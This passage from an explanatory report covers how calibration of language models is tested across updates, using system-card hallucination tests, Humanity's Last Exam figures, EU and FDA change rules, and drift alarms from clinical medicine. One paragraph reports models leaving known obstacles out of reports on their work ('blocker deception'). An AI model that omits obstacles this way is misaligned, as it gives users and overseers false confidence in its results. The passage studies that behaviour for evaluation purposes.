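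OpenAI sensibly used the same prompts for the old and new models and included high-stakes questions as a separate group. It also counted errors per claim, which prevents a model from improving its score just by writing shorter answers. But the tests don't measure confidence or abstention. The grader could search the web, and OpenAI doesn't state whether the tested models could too.

An error rate doesn't determine calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a 10% error rate and an average confidence of 90%, and a change lowers its error rate to 4%. The model is now 6 points underconfident if its average confidence stays at 90%, and 4 points overconfident if its average confidence rises to 100%.

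The baseline also limits what the August results can show. GPT-5.5 Instant is the right comparison for ChatGPT users, who had been using it until then. But a developer who uses both the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol would want to know how they differ, and this comparison can't show that. OpenAI also ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most ChatGPT use happens there, although the update gave paying users a slider to choose more reasoning.

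The same update shows how a repeated test can catch a regression. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant. When OpenAI tried the model on real users, it found no increase in undesirable responses. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed. These tests would not have revealed a similar drop in calibration.

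Later OpenAI cards follow the same pattern. The hallucination section of the September card for GPT-6 Astra covers only conversations that users had flagged. It counts how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, particularly at low reasoning settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update to two other models, also has a hallucination test on user-flagged cases and a Broken Search Tool test.

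OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent that hides an obstacle gives its user too much confidence in the result without stating a number. A calibration test based on stated percentages could miss this, so it's worth checking whether an agent's written report agrees with its stated confidence.

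Anthropic uses the word calibration more broadly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one component of honesty, meaning that a model expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. In the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In an exercise with teams of biologists, the model had overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. This finding is useful, but it assesses the model's scientific judgment and can't be compared across versions as an ECE can.

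These cards are consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's wider check of public reports. OpenAI already has fixed prompts, a grader and older models for comparison. To check calibration, it would still need to ask each model how sure it is.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs does ask. Its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam prompts each model for an answer and a confidence, and lists 55 entries, nearly all with a root-mean-square calibration error. If a model stated 100% on every question, this error would equal the share of questions it got wrong. That gives a useful comparison for the figures of late November 2026:

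| Place by accuracy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| 6 | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| 20 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| 21 | 19.4% | 65 | 81 |
| 55 | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |

Calibration errors have fallen as models have improved, but much of the decline comes from higher accuracy. Every model with an error of 80 or more gets about 12% or less of the questions right. The third-place model is hardly better calibrated than one that gives 100% confidence every time, but the second-place model has nearly the same accuracy and an error of 20, so a low error is possible even on very hard questions.

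A developer can use this test before and after a change, but Scale Labs, which grades all the answers with o3-mini, warns that a different grader or prompt could change results slightly. About 14% of the 2,500 questions, or roughly 350, require a diagram or figure. That is enough to detect a change of about 7.5 points in the overconfidence gap on image questions if s is 0.5.

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released HLE-Rolling, a second version of Humanity's Last Exam that corrects errors and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. If these changes turned a tenth of a model's answers from right to wrong while its confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence gap would grow by 10 percentage points even though the model hadn't changed.

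### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count. Providers of high-risk systems must also state accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't single out calibration, so a drop in it matters legally only if it affects one of these broader requirements.

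Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Calibration can fail after a modification that uses a tiny fraction of that. The instruction tuning that multiplied Gemma2-2B's ECE by six would be far below the threshold.

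The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering the changes listed above. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their risk reports when a model's capabilities or behavior change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. But the chapter covers only the most capable models and addresses large-scale risks, such as help with weapons, so a company wouldn't have to update its report because a chatbot had become overconfident in its tax advice.

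A developer could base its re-testing plan on the "predetermined change control plan" that a manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their likely benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. The tests cover calibration only if the manufacturer includes it in the plan. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

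Any developer could adopt the same format voluntarily. A plan might let the team replace the search engine, require 784 paired questions with the tool on and another set with it broken, and set a tolerance of 5 points. If the new version fails, the team keeps the old search engine. Writing the plan beforehand removes the temptation to choose a more favorable metric after seeing the results.

### Watching for drift between tests

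A fixed test can't detect a change in what users ask. Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer, because hospitals keep using risk-prediction models for years after they are built. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years of admissions. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but increasingly overestimated that risk. Monitoring only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed this. The overestimates were closely linked to changes in how often the injury occurred.

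*Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) presents an alarm for calibration drift. The system maintains a calibration curve, which relates predicted risk to actual outcomes, and adjusts it slightly after each new outcome. The distance between a prediction and the curve estimates the current calibration error. The system keeps a window of recent errors and repeatedly compares the newer ones with the older ones. When the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older data.

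The system accurately detected drift in simulations and in case studies with clinical data. In the simulations, the data left in the window came mostly from after the drift began, so it was suitable for updating the model. Using this data avoids the common mistake of recalibrating on a mixture of data from before and after the change.

The method should work for a language model that states its confidence, but outcomes are harder to get because nobody checks most of a chatbot's answers, whereas a hospital eventually learns whether a patient's kidneys failed. The developer would have to grade a random sample of answers. The answers users complain about are mostly wrong, so grading only those would make any model look overconfident. If confidence minus outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, the developer would need to grade 784 answers to detect a 5-point drift from a well-measured baseline,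 which takes about 16 days at 50 answers a day.
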